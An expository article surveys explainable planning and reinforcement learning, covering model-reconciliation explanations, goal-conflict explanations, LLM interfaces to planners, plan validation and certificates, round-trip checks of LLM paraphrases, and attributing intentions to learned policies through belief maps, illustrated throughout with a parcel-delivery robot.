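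Suppose a visitor thinks the lab door is unlocked. The visitor expects the robot to take the parcel, enter the lab and put the parcel down, which takes three steps and three minutes. Hearing that the delivery would take 14 minutes without the key won't help, because in the visitor's model the robot needs neither the key nor the loading bay. The visitor needs to hear that the door is locked.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this observation into a search problem. They write Mᴿ for the planner's model and Mᴴ for the listener's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and it is infinite if the plan doesn't work there. C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. The robot's plan π* needs explaining when

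C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ), but C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ).

The plan is optimal in the planner's model but not in the listener's. In the visitor's model, C*(Mᴴ) is three minutes, and the robot's seven-step plan has infinite cost because the robot can't unlock a door that isn't locked.

An explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model. To define a correction, the researchers write each model as a set Γ(M) of small statements, such as "the initial state contains f", "action a has precondition f" or "action a has cost c". A correction adds one statement that is in the planner's model or removes one that isn't. An explanation is *complete* if π* is optimal in the corrected model M̂. The smallest complete explanation, which they call a minimally complete explanation, is the solution to

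minimize |Γ(M̂) Δ Γ(Mᴴ)| subject to C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂),

where Δ collects the statements that are in one set but not in the other.

The program finds this explanation with A*, a standard search algorithm, applied to models instead of routes:

1. Put the listener's model in a queue, with no corrections.
2. Take out the model with the fewest corrections and compute the cost of its best plan.
3. If the robot's plan is equally cheap in that model, return the corrections.
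4. Otherwise, add to the queue every model that is one correction closer to the planner's, and go back to step 2.

The PDDL model of the parcel task stores "locked" and "unlocked" as separate facts, so the search has four models to consider.

| Corrections to the visitor's model | Best plan in that model | Robot's seven-step plan in that model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Straight through the door, 3 minutes | Impossible, as the door isn't locked |
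| Remove "unlocked" | Loading bay, 14 minutes | Impossible, as the door isn't locked |
| Add "locked" | Straight through the door, 3 minutes | Possible, but takes 7 minutes |
| Both | Fetch the key, 7 minutes | Optimal |

The second and third models are physically impossible, since a door is either locked or unlocked, but the search still passes through them before stopping at the fourth. A person would count the two corrections as one fact, so the robot can simply say, "The lab door is locked." The third row also shows why it isn't enough for the listener to see that the plan would work. Under that model, the visitor would accept that the robot can fetch the key but still wonder why it needs to.

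### How small an explanation should be

The agent could also give a complete explanation by listing every difference between the models, but most of them may be irrelevant. Suppose the visitor also thinks that each move through the loading bay takes five minutes instead of six. The detour would then take 12 minutes, still longer than seven, so the explanation doesn't need to correct this error. In tests where Chakraborti and colleagues randomly removed ten parts of a planetary rover's action model, one or two corrections were enough. In a logistics domain with five differences, the smallest explanation needed four or five of them.

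There may also be several smallest explanations. If the visitor thought that each loading bay move took two minutes, the detour would seem to take six, and the robot would have to correct that too. Correcting either move would be enough, because the detour would then seem to take ten minutes, though the visitor would still be wrong about the other move. Another version of the survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), notes that people value such formally equivalent corrections differently, so the size of an explanation isn't enough to decide which one to give.

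A minimal explanation can stop working when the listener learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. For a person who knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks in its arm, the smallest explanation is that it can't move otherwise. If the person later learns that the torso must be low too, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, the plan seems to be missing a step.

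The researchers therefore define a *monotonic* explanation, which no further correction can undo. For Fetch, it states that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. To find the smallest explanation of this kind, the search starts instead from the planner's model and looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned. This took more than half an hour in each of the four rover problems, compared with under two minutes for a minimally complete explanation.

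Even the search that needs less computation becomes slow when the models differ a lot, because k differences can give 2ᵏ models and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one it tests. In one block-stacking problem, the time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a faster version that replaces the test for optimality with simpler conditions. In two logistics problems, it returned three corrections, but a complete explanation needs at least five, so the listener would still have had reason to expect a different plan.

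### Where the listener's model comes from

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the listener's model in PDDL, though they state that a real system would have to learn it. They also assume that the listener can find the best plan in a model as reliably as the planner can. A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), describes the model to be corrected as the person's estimate of the robot's model. This differs slightly from the person's own view of the world, since a visitor may know that the door is locked and still think that the robot doesn't know.

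If the robot is wrong about what the listener believes, it may give a true explanation that doesn't help. Suppose the visitor knows the door is locked but thinks the key is in the hall. The visitor expects a five-minute plan and is surprised to see the robot leave for the office. If the robot assumes the visitor thinks the door is open, it will say, "The lab door is locked." The visitor already knew that and is still puzzled. If the robot assumes the visitor's model is correct, it will say nothing.

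Krarup and colleagues avoid this problem because the listener supplies the foil by asking a question, so their program doesn't need to know what the listener believes. But people have to know what to ask, and they have to work out for themselves why two plans differ. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, in which the robot considers several possible models of the listener and narrows them down in conversation.

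The planner's model can also be wrong, and every correction moves the listener towards it. If somebody changed the lock last night and the planner's model still has the old one, the explanation would lead a colleague who knew about the change to expect the old key to work. The researchers allow for the listener to dispute an explanation and correct the robot instead, but their algorithm doesn't cover that conversation.

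They also point out that the rule about corrections keeps explanations honest. Without it, the program could use any change that makes the plan look optimal, even one that contradicts its own model. It could falsely tell the visitor that the lab's owner insists on the key. An explanation is complete if it would convince an ideal reasoner, so completeness is a standard of plausibility. Restricting corrections to statements from the planner's model makes the explanation faithful, at least to that model.

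### Goals that exclude each other

Some questions are about what the user wants from a plan rather than about a single action. A user may have more wishes than any plan can satisfy and may not know at first which ones conflict. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a tool for this situation that uses a framework Eifler and other colleagues published earlier that year.

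The framework uses plan properties, which are conditions a plan either meets or doesn't, such as "the parcel reaches the lab" or "the same truck carries packages 0 and 2". A set of properties X *excludes* a set Y if every plan that meets all the properties in X fails at least one in Y. To find all such dependencies, the program computes the minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of properties that no plan can meet together, although a plan exists for every smaller selection from the set.

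Suppose the parcel robot has at most ten minutes, and a colleague asks why it doesn't leave the key in the office. The robot can deliver the parcel within ten minutes or leave the key where it is, but it can't do both, because the detour takes 14 minutes. These two properties form a minimal unsolvable subset. The robot can answer, "If I left the key in the office, I could not deliver the parcel within ten minutes." With a limit of 14 minutes, the robot could do both.

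The replanning method would show the colleague one alternative plan. The dependency covers all plans within the limit, so it holds whichever alternative the planner finds. But the program has to prove that no suitable plan exists, and the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of properties.

Eifler and Hoffmann's example has two trucks with limited fuel, five packages and 11 properties, which produce ten minimal conflicts. They tried the tool with six planning researchers, who had to collect as many points as possible by choosing which properties to enforce. The three who could ask questions all reached nine points, after 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up early, and the other two averaged 8.5 points after ten attempts. The study is little more than a trial of the software, because it had so few participants and all were colleagues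 who knew the framework.

### A language model between the user and the planner

In that tool, users choose their questions from lists. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, let users type questions in their own words. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, handles the wording, and conventional algorithms do the planning. The system divides the work as follows:

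| Task | Done by |
|---|---|
| Recognize the type of question and the goals it mentions | Language model |
| Suggest one to three questions the user could ask | Language model |
| Translate a new goal into a logical formula | Language model |
| Find a plan for the chosen goals | Planner |
| Compute the conflicts between goals and the ways to resolve them | Conflict solver, built on the planner |
| Turn the solver's result into a reply, and answer follow-up questions | Language model |

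The system recognizes six types of question. If the chosen goals can't all be achieved together, the user can ask why, or how to make the task solvable. If a plan exists, the user can ask why it doesn't meet a certain goal, what would happen if it had to, whether it could, and how it could.

For example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The parent has a plan that includes the match and asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The language model classifies this as a "how" question about the cooking goal. The solver looks for the smallest sets of goals the parent could drop to make room for dinner, and returns a set containing only the match. The language model then writes, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

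To answer a "why not" question, the solver takes every minimal conflict that consists of the requested goals and goals the plan already meets. It removes the requested goals from each conflict, and the remaining goals are the ones that conflict with the request. In the parcel example with the ten-minute limit, the colleague asks about leaving the key in the office. Removing that goal leaves the delivery, so the delivery is the reason the plan doesn't include it.

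Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people without planning expertise. They had 15 minutes to choose among 19 activities for a family's afternoon. Each activity was worth points, and the best possible total was 27. One group of 66 talked to the language model, while a control group of 65 picked questions from a menu and received template answers. Both groups got their information from the same type of solver.

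The conversations did not lead to significantly better choices. The language-model group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5, and about one person in seven in each group reached the maximum. However, the language-model group rated its interface as significantly more helpful. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33, while the template group showed no such relation. The researchers suggest that active users benefit more from a conversation, but it is equally possible that more motivated participants asked more questions and tried harder.

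The researchers reviewed 100 of the questions by hand and found that the language model had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most of the errors were in deciding where to send the question. For instance, the model asked for an unnecessary clarification, or treated a new question as a follow-up and answered without consulting the solver. The interface shows users how the system has interpreted their question before giving the solver's answer, so they have a chance to notice a mistranslation.

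Other parts of the system remain untested. The researchers switched off the translation of new goals so that everyone would work on the same task. They also computed all 224 conflicts in advance, so the study doesn't show how long users would wait for answers about a new problem. They did not measure whether the language model's replies matched the solver's results.

That last gap matters most for faithfulness, because the solver's guarantee covers the conflicts but not the language model's description of them. The model has instructions to be as concise as possible, and it has to select and summarize when there are many conflicts. If it shortened the parcel robot's answer to "I can't deliver the parcel without the key", the reply would sound clear but be false, because the robot could still use the loading bay if it had 14 minutes.

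## How can a program check an explanation against a symbolic plan?

How a program should check a sentence about a plan depends on what the sentence claims. Some sentences need only a lookup, but to find the error in "I can't deliver the parcel without the key", the program has to search for a way to deliver the parcel without using the key.

| Sentence | Test | Result for the parcel plan |
|---|---|---|
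| "I will take the key." | Look up the step in the plan | True |
| "I will take the parcel before I enter the lab." | Check the ordering constraints | True |
| "I take the key so that I can unlock the door." | Look for a causal link between the two steps | True |
| "This plan gets the parcel to the lab." | Simulate the plan | True |
| "I must take the key." | Ban the step and plan again | False, because the robot could use the loading bay |
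| "This is the quickest plan." | Check a proof that no plan costs less | True |

### Simulating the plan

A program that tests whether a plan reaches its goal is called a validator. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, define its task precisely. Any fact missing from a state counts as false. Starting from the initial state, the validator works through the plan:

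1. Check that the model contains the next action and allows it for the objects in question.
2. Check that the action's preconditions hold in the current state. If they don't, reject the plan.
3. Remove the facts D that the action makes false, then add the facts A that it makes true. The state s becomes (s ∖ D) ∪ A.
4. Repeat until the plan ends, then check that the goal holds in the final state.

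For the parcel plan, the validator computes these states:

| After step | Robot | Parcel | Key | Lab door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | hall | hall | office | locked |
| 1. Go to the office | office | hall | office | locked |
| 2. Take the key | office | hall | held | locked |
| 3. Return to the hall | hall | hall | held | locked |
| 4. Unlock the lab door | hall | hall | held | unlocked |
| 5. Take the parcel | hall | held | held | unlocked |
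| 6. Enter the lab | lab | held | held | unlocked |
| 7. Put the parcel down | lab | lab | held | unlocked |

Each row meets the preconditions of the next step, and the last row meets the goal, so the plan is valid. If step 2 were missing, the validator would reject the plan at the unlocking step because the robot wouldn't be holding the key.

Validators can have bugs too. The standard validator, VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), checked several thousand plans at a planning competition, but Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it could accept a wrong plan. If an action required a fact about the objects OA and OB, VAL accepted the same fact about O and AOB, probably because both pairs of names spell "OAOB" when joined. They wrote their own validator in Isabelle, a system for machine-checked proofs, and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid.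 The proof doesn't cover the parser that reads the PDDL files.

Plans whose actions have durations are harder to validate. If a battery must never fall below a minimum charge, for example, the program must check the charge throughout each action, not just at the start and end. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a verified validator for such plans, and warns that ambiguities in planning languages lead to different interpretations of what counts as a correct plan.

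### Useful or necessary?

A program can confirm "I take the key to unlock the door" by finding a causal link between those steps in the plan. To test "I must take the key", it can replan with the key banned, as Krarup and colleagues do. The planner then finds the 14-minute detour, so the claim is false. Deleting the step from the original plan wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only that the remaining six steps don't work on their own.

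However, a search that found no such plan would not prove "must". Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) introduce certificates for this situation in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*. A certificate proves that every plan for a task costs at least a certain amount, or that the task has no plan. The planner produces it during the search, and an independent program can verify it. In a building with no loading bay, a certificate that the task is unsolvable without the key would confirm "I must take the key."

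A certificate can also confirm that a plan is the quickest, as the parcel plan shows. Any delivery through the loading bay includes two six-minute moves, so it takes more than 12 minutes. Any delivery through the lab door requires the robot to fetch the key from the office, return, unlock the door, pick up the parcel, carry it in and put it down, which takes at least seven one-minute steps. The parcel plan takes seven minutes, so no plan is quicker.

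### Explanations built as proofs

A program can also build an explanation so that it is correct from the start. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turn the plan into logical statements and construct each explanation as a proof. They write CR(s, p, s′) when step s makes true a fact p that step s′ needs, and Nec(s) when step s is necessary. Two of their rules use causal links:

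- If CR(s, g, goal), then Nec(s). A step is necessary if it achieves part of the goal.
- If CR(s, p, s′) and Nec(s′), then Nec(s). A step is necessary if it makes another necessary step possible.

Applied to the key, the rules give a proof in four steps:

1. Putting the parcel down achieves the goal, so it is necessary.
2. Entering the lab makes it possible to put the parcel down there, so it is necessary.
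3. Unlocking the door makes it possible to enter the lab, so it is necessary.
4. Taking the key makes it possible to unlock the door, so it is necessary.

Other rules use the planner's hierarchy. In one phone example, the user has to press "send by email" because that action is part of sending a picture, the task the user gave the planner. The program can also explain steps in terms of these larger tasks, which makes the proofs shorter.

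Some steps are ordered for a different reason. Taking the parcel doesn't help the robot enter the lab, but it has to come first because entering the lab takes the robot out of the hall, where the parcel is. Planning researchers call it a threat when one step would undo a condition that another step needs. Seegebarth and colleagues record which orderings the planner added to avoid threats, so the program can give that reason too.

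They use "necessary" in a weaker sense than the everyday "must", and point out that a different plan may do without the step. Even a pointless step can be necessary under the rules. Suppose a poor planner sends the robot to the office and back before it takes the parcel through the loading bay. Going to the office makes the return trip possible, and the return trip puts the robot in the hall, where it can take the parcel. Both moves therefore count as necessary. Deleting only one would ruin the plan, but deleting both would save two minutes. Krarup and colleagues define a stricter standard, under which no group of actions in the plan may be redundant together.

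Correctness also doesn't determine which explanation to give. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their program on a plan with 26 actions and 21 larger tasks. Within two seconds per step, it found between 1 and 8,147 explanations for each step, with an average of 961. They left choosing between these proofs and translating them into readable text to future work. They suggest skipping parts of a proof that the listener already knows, but acknowledge that the proof is then technically no longer correct.

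### When a language model shortens the text

Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, use a language model to rewrite comparisons between plans that a program has put together from formal statements. They use an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations with rules for drawing conclusions. The plans come from 18 runs in which a robot and a person inspected computer parts together, so the texts describe completed work rather than intentions. The system has four stages:

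1. It computes the number of tasks, the duration and the cost of each run. The cost is the number of times the robot was unsure and left a part to the person.
2. It applies rules to infer which plans are faster or cheaper than others, and which are typical.
3. It retrieves the facts that distinguish two plans and joins them into a text.
4. A language model, gpt-oss:20b, rewrites the text with instructions to make it shorter and easier while keeping the meaning.

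At the most detailed setting, rewriting shortened the average text from 1,789 words to 132. In the published example, the shorter text kept every comparison and number.

To measure whether the meaning was preserved in all 153 pairs of plans, the researchers compared word counts. They removed common words such as "and" and "the", represented the counts in each text as vectors a and b, and computed their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the level of detail. They concluded that the rewriting had preserved the meaning.

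This measure can't support that conclusion because it ignores word order. If a language model swapped the routes in "The key route is faster than the loading bay route," the sentence would become false but still score a perfect 1 for similarity, because its word counts would be the same. The true paraphrase "Fetching the key saves time" would score only 0.18, because "key" is the only content word it shares with the original. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also checked the explanations for unexpected content, but they don't report how many contained factual errors.

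### Translating the text back

A round-trip check is a stricter test. A second translator turns the shortened text back into formal claims, and a program compares these with the original facts. For the parcel robot, the translator would turn "I take the key so that I can unlock the door" into a causal link between the two steps, and the program would find that link in the plan.

The check is reliable only if the translation is accurate. If the translator also turned "I must take the key" into a causal link, the program would accept a false sentence. A different mistranslation could make it reject a true one.

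Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a related check on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. A language model turned each rule into a logical formula, described the formula in English, and turned that description into a second formula. A solver tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. Before any repairs, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the type of law.

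Passing the check was useful evidence, but not proof. A separate model compared the original rules with the English descriptions. Across all the repair methods, it found a contradiction or a lack of connection in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. These rates are rough because that model also makes mistakes. The check can also miss errors. If the first formula leaves out a condition, the English description and the second formula will probably leave it out too, so the formulas will match even though both are wrong.

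Because a symbolic plan is already formal, the program can compare the explanation's translated claims with the plan itself rather than with another translation. *ITPEval* (2026) shows why this matters with an example from mathematics. The original formal statement was about whole numbers, but its English version left that out. Two successive translations back into formal language both used real numbers, so they agreed with each other but not with the original.

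The check can still miss an error if the writer and the translator share a misunderstanding. Mellish and Evans's program used "meanwhile" for steps that could happen in any order. If a language model wrote "meanwhile" with that meaning and then read it back the same way, the check would pass, even though a person would think the steps had to happen at the same time.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how separate the two translators need to be. The tool checks whether a formal specification matches an English requirement. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, and another compares that description with the requirement. On 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, the tool's recall, averaged across matching and mismatched pairs, was between 88% and 93%. A single model that had the same guidance but saw both the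 specification and the requirement scored between 83% and 89%.

When the first model could see the requirement, the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the mismatches. Using one strong model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, for both jobs changed the overall score by at most 1.1 points. In this test, hiding the expected answer mattered more than using different models. This suggests that the model translating a plan explanation shouldn't see the plan, because it might correct the explanation's mistakes without reporting them. But the two-step method isn't always worthwhile. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the tool scored within a point of a single call to the same model with the same guidance.

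A program that checks only the sentences in an explanation will miss harmful omissions. "I will take the parcel to the lab" may be true, but it doesn't warn a colleague who needs the shared key in five minutes that the agent will be using it. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a two-way check of whether each clause in either version has a counterpart in the other. Applied to a whole plan, this check would reject every summary, because summaries leave out parts of the plan. Somebody therefore has to decide which facts an explanation must include, such as any use of a shared key.

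### How accurately language models translate

Recent studies mostly measure how well models translate English into PDDL. In 2025, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* found that most models struggled to produce fully correct PDDL from instructions. Translating goals alone is easier. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a set of 90 goals for video game testing and other planning tasks. The models translated between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly.

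Half of those goals could not be expressed in the planning model, and the correct response was to point this out. Each language model instead wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45. The same mistake could affect a round-trip check. If the parcel robot's text mentioned that the loading bay was icy, a translator should report that the planner's model contains nothing about ice. If it substituted the nearest available fact, the program might approve a reason that the planner never used.

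Complete problem files, which include the objects and the initial state, are harder. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write such files and repair them after automatic checks. A file passed if a planner could solve it, VAL accepted the plan and a language model judged the file faithful to the description. On problems with time or numbers, 73% of the files passed when the model had seen one example, but only 7% matched the reference file. Newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, showed the same general pattern.

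A file can differ from the reference and still be correct, so 7% understates the accuracy. But passing the checks isn't good evidence of accuracy. When the researchers reviewed 24 files by hand, they agreed with the language-model judge on only 13. The judge had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

### When the model is wrong

All these tests compare the text with the planner's model, so they can't detect errors in the model itself. Even a plan with a certificate can fail if, for example, somebody has changed a lock and the model is out of date.

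The model can also be wrong about what people want. In an example from Amster and colleagues, a program should sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. Their test set included 182 mismatched pairs of requirements and specifications, and the verifier reported success on every one. Similarly, the parcel plan achieves the goal "parcel in lab" even if the sender wanted it in the lab's refrigerator. To detect either mistake, a program needs information from outside the model, such as a sensor reading from the lock or an answer from the sender.

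## What can be said about the intentions of a learned policy?

A robot that learned its errands by trial and error has a policy, often computed from a table of numbers or a neural network, but no written plan to check an explanation against. People will still say that the robot goes to the office to deliver the parcel. This is true only if something in the policy or its training connects the trip with the delivery.

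### What a learned value contains

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. Suppose engineers train the parcel robot this way, so that it gets 100 points for delivering the parcel and loses one point per minute.

Many learning methods estimate a Q-value, the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

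Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. In the parcel example, γ is 1.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each action. If action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the update is

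Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

When the trained robot stands in the hall holding the parcel, going to the office is worth 94 points, because the work would take six more minutes that way. Going to the loading bay is worth 87, because the work would take 13 more minutes that way. The robot chooses the office because it has the higher value, and a program could truthfully report that as the cause. But neither number includes any information about a key, a door or a lab.

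### Desire, belief and action

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin look for a meaning of "intention" that doesn't require a plan. They start from a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in which an agent acts with the intention of bringing about X if it wants X, believes its action might bring X about, and acts because of that belief.

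The parcel robot meets the first condition if a reward for delivery counts as wanting the delivery. It is harder to say whether it meets the other two. During training, trips to the office tended to end in deliveries, which raised the value of going there, and this value is why the robot now goes. This could be called acting on a belief, but Ashton and Franklin suspect that this is too loose a use of the word, since an agent without a model of the world has nothing that represents the delivery as a result of the trip.

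Duff also offers a test of failure, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. For an agent with learned values, Ashton and Franklin suggest testing for disappointment. Without the delivery, the parcel robot would collect far less than the 94 points it had estimated, so this test also counts the delivery as intended and the missing key as a side effect.

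They add that whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means. On this view, a recommender system that can keep its users engaged only by changing their tastes would intend to change those tastes.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* includes a version of its intention test based only on behaviour, which is whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were already certain. This works for an agent that adapts to changes in its situation. Engineers could retrain the parcel robot in a building where a colleague always delivers the parcel anyway, and see whether it still fetches the key. A robot with a frozen policy would still fetch the key, because nothing it observes has changed.

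Other researchers score intentions from the policy's effects. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an intention quotient, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close a policy comes to achieving or avoiding a given goal. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) builds a graph of an agent's observed behaviour and attributes an intention once the evidence passes a threshold that the user sets. The program can then answer "What do you intend to do now?" A lower threshold yields more answers but less reliable ones. Scores like these can't separate aims from side effects without further tests. If a robot always takes the key from the office, the office always ends up without a key, so the robot scores highly for both outcomes even if it only aims at one.

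Ashton and Franklin conclude that even if a model-free agent has intentions, it can't explain them by itself. The explanation requires a model of the world, ideally the environment in which the agent learned.

### Two futures with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, propose recording an agent's expected future during learning to find out which future states led it to value one action above another. Their argument starts from a small task with no chance events and no discounting.

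The agent begins in state s₀, where action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂. Neither action earns any reward. The agent then acts once more and the episode ends.

| State | Reward for a₀ | Reward for a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0 (leads to s₁) | 0 (leads to s₂) |
| s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 |

The best total is 2 on either branch, so both first actions have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell whether the agent will pass through s₁ or s₂. Yau and colleagues call this value ambiguity. They use it to prove that no explanation of the expected future can be recovered after training if a task has several optimal policies.

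### The belief map

Their remedy is a second table, H, which they call a belief map. For each state and action, H(s, a) holds a whole grid of numbers, the discounted count of how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action from then on. Each time the agent updates Q, it also updates H:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1₍s,a₎ + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a))

The term 1₍s,a₎ is a grid with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Action a\* is the one with the highest Q-value in s′. The rule has the same form as the Q-learning update, except that it adds up visits instead of rewards, and it doesn't change what the agent learns.

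Let R be the grid of rewards for every state and action, and write H(s, a) · R for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The map is consistent with the Q-table if

H(s, a) · R = Q(s, a) for every s and a.

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this holds throughout training if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action. At the start, both sides are zero. Now suppose that the equation holds before an update. Afterwards, the new map gives

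H_new(s, a) · R = (1 − α) H(s, a) · R + α(1₍s,a₎ · R + γH(s′, a\*) · R)

= (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α(r + γQ(s′, a\*))

= Q_new(s, a).

The second line uses the assumption for the old entries and the fact that 1₍s,a₎ picks out the reward r. The last step holds because Q(s′, a\*) is the maximum in the Q-learning rule.

In the two-branch task, suppose the learning rate is ½ and the agent takes a₀ in s₁ for the first time. Its Q-value rises from 0 to 1, and the map records half a visit to that state and action. Half a visit times a reward of 2 is 1, so the two tables already agree, although both are still far from their final values. Once learning has settled, the maps for the two first actions are:

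| State and action | Reward | Visits if the agent starts with a₀ | Visits if it starts with a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, a₀ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s₀, a₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s₁, a₀ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| s₁, a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂, a₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂, a₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Visits × reward** | | **2** | **2** |

The maps have no visit in common, yet they give the same Q-value.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a map is right. A map with two visits to s₁, a₁ would also give 2, although no episode could contain both visits. H is credible because it was learned from the same transitions as Q, with the same weights. The equation is mainly useful for catching bugs, and Yau and colleagues used it to check their code.

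### How far the impossibility result reaches

The theorem sounds broader than its proof, which shows that a single value doesn't determine the future. Someone who has the whole Q-table usually knows more than one value, and may also know where each action leads and how the agent breaks ties. If the agent breaks ties by taking the lower-numbered action, it will take a₀ in s₀, reach s₁, and take a₀ again because the table values it at 2 there and the alternative at 1. A program can simulate this path after training, without a belief map. It can also answer the contrastive question of what would change if the agent began with a₁.

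The result does rule out predicting an agent's future from the behaviour of other agents with similar Q-values, the application Yau and colleagues mention.

Even a complete simulation can't always recover which futures shaped a learned value. If we add a starting state p whose only action leads to s₀, each training update for p uses whichever action the agent currently ranks first in s₀, and ties can fall either way. The finished map for p could then hold w visits to the s₁ branch and 1 − w visits to the s₂ branch, for any w between 0 and 1. The value of p is 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 in every case. Because the Q-table doesn't store w, anyone who wants to know which futures shaped the value has to record them during training.

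### What the agent will do and what it learned to expect

A belief map shows what the agent learned to expect, which can differ from what a simulation shows it will do in the environment as it is now.

Suppose that a gate in the loading bay was usually shut during training. A robot that went there had to return to the hall and fetch the key anyway, so the belief map for "go to the loading bay" includes visits to the office. The gate is now open, and in a simulation of the detour the robot goes straight through to the lab, but the actual robot still avoids the loading bay. "The detour would take 13 minutes" is true of the building, but the robot avoids the detour because of a low value it learned from trips when the gate was shut.

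Yau and colleagues found such a gap in blackjack. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded games. The second agent's belief map exaggerated the chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why the agent stopped drawing too early.

The gap can also come from the agent's coarse representation of its surroundings. In a cart-pole balancing task, the same starting position always leads to the same movements, so every simulation from that position follows the same path. The belief map still spread over many states, because the agent's table sorted positions and speeds into only 162 groups. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes of equal value, which is a real case of the ambiguity in the two-branch task.

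One of the method's two limits is size. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so the Q-table has 3,000 entries and a full belief map has nine million.

The other limitation is that the guarantee does not hold for deep networks, where one network approximates Q and another approximates H. Both networks start from random numbers, so the proof fails at its first step. Yau and colleagues still found the learned maps informative, but they warn that the method could attribute the wrong intention to such an agent and lead someone to make a harmful correction.

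A belief map also adds up visits over time, so it doesn't show their order. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) recovers some of that order by having the agent's own network predict each of the next N rewards instead of their sum. For the parcel robot, these predictions would show when the 100 points should arrive, but not that a key is involved.

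Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict events instead. After the policy has finished learning, they train a separate explainer to estimate the probability that each event will happen a given number of steps ahead. In their taxi example, the taxi uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With ten units of fuel, the explainer predicted that the taxi would collect the passenger in step 4 or 5 and drop them off around step 9 or 10. With nine units, it predicted a stop for fuel between steps 4 and 12 and no pickup until about step 18. A template could turn the second prediction into "I will refuel before I collect the passenger."

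The task was small enough to compute the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check the explainer's estimates against them. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, but the largest single errors reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't choose, so an answer to "why not go east?" could occasionally be badly wrong. Because the explainer learned from the environment after the policy did, it describes what will happen, not where the policy's values came from.

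### Rules and rationales

An early way to describe a policy in words was to say when it takes each action. Hayes and Shah did this for robots in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017). A user can ask, "When will you do this?" To answer, their program collects the combinations of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a speed is high, under which the agent took the action. It then shortens them with an algorithm for simplifying logical expressions and uses the result to fill in a template.

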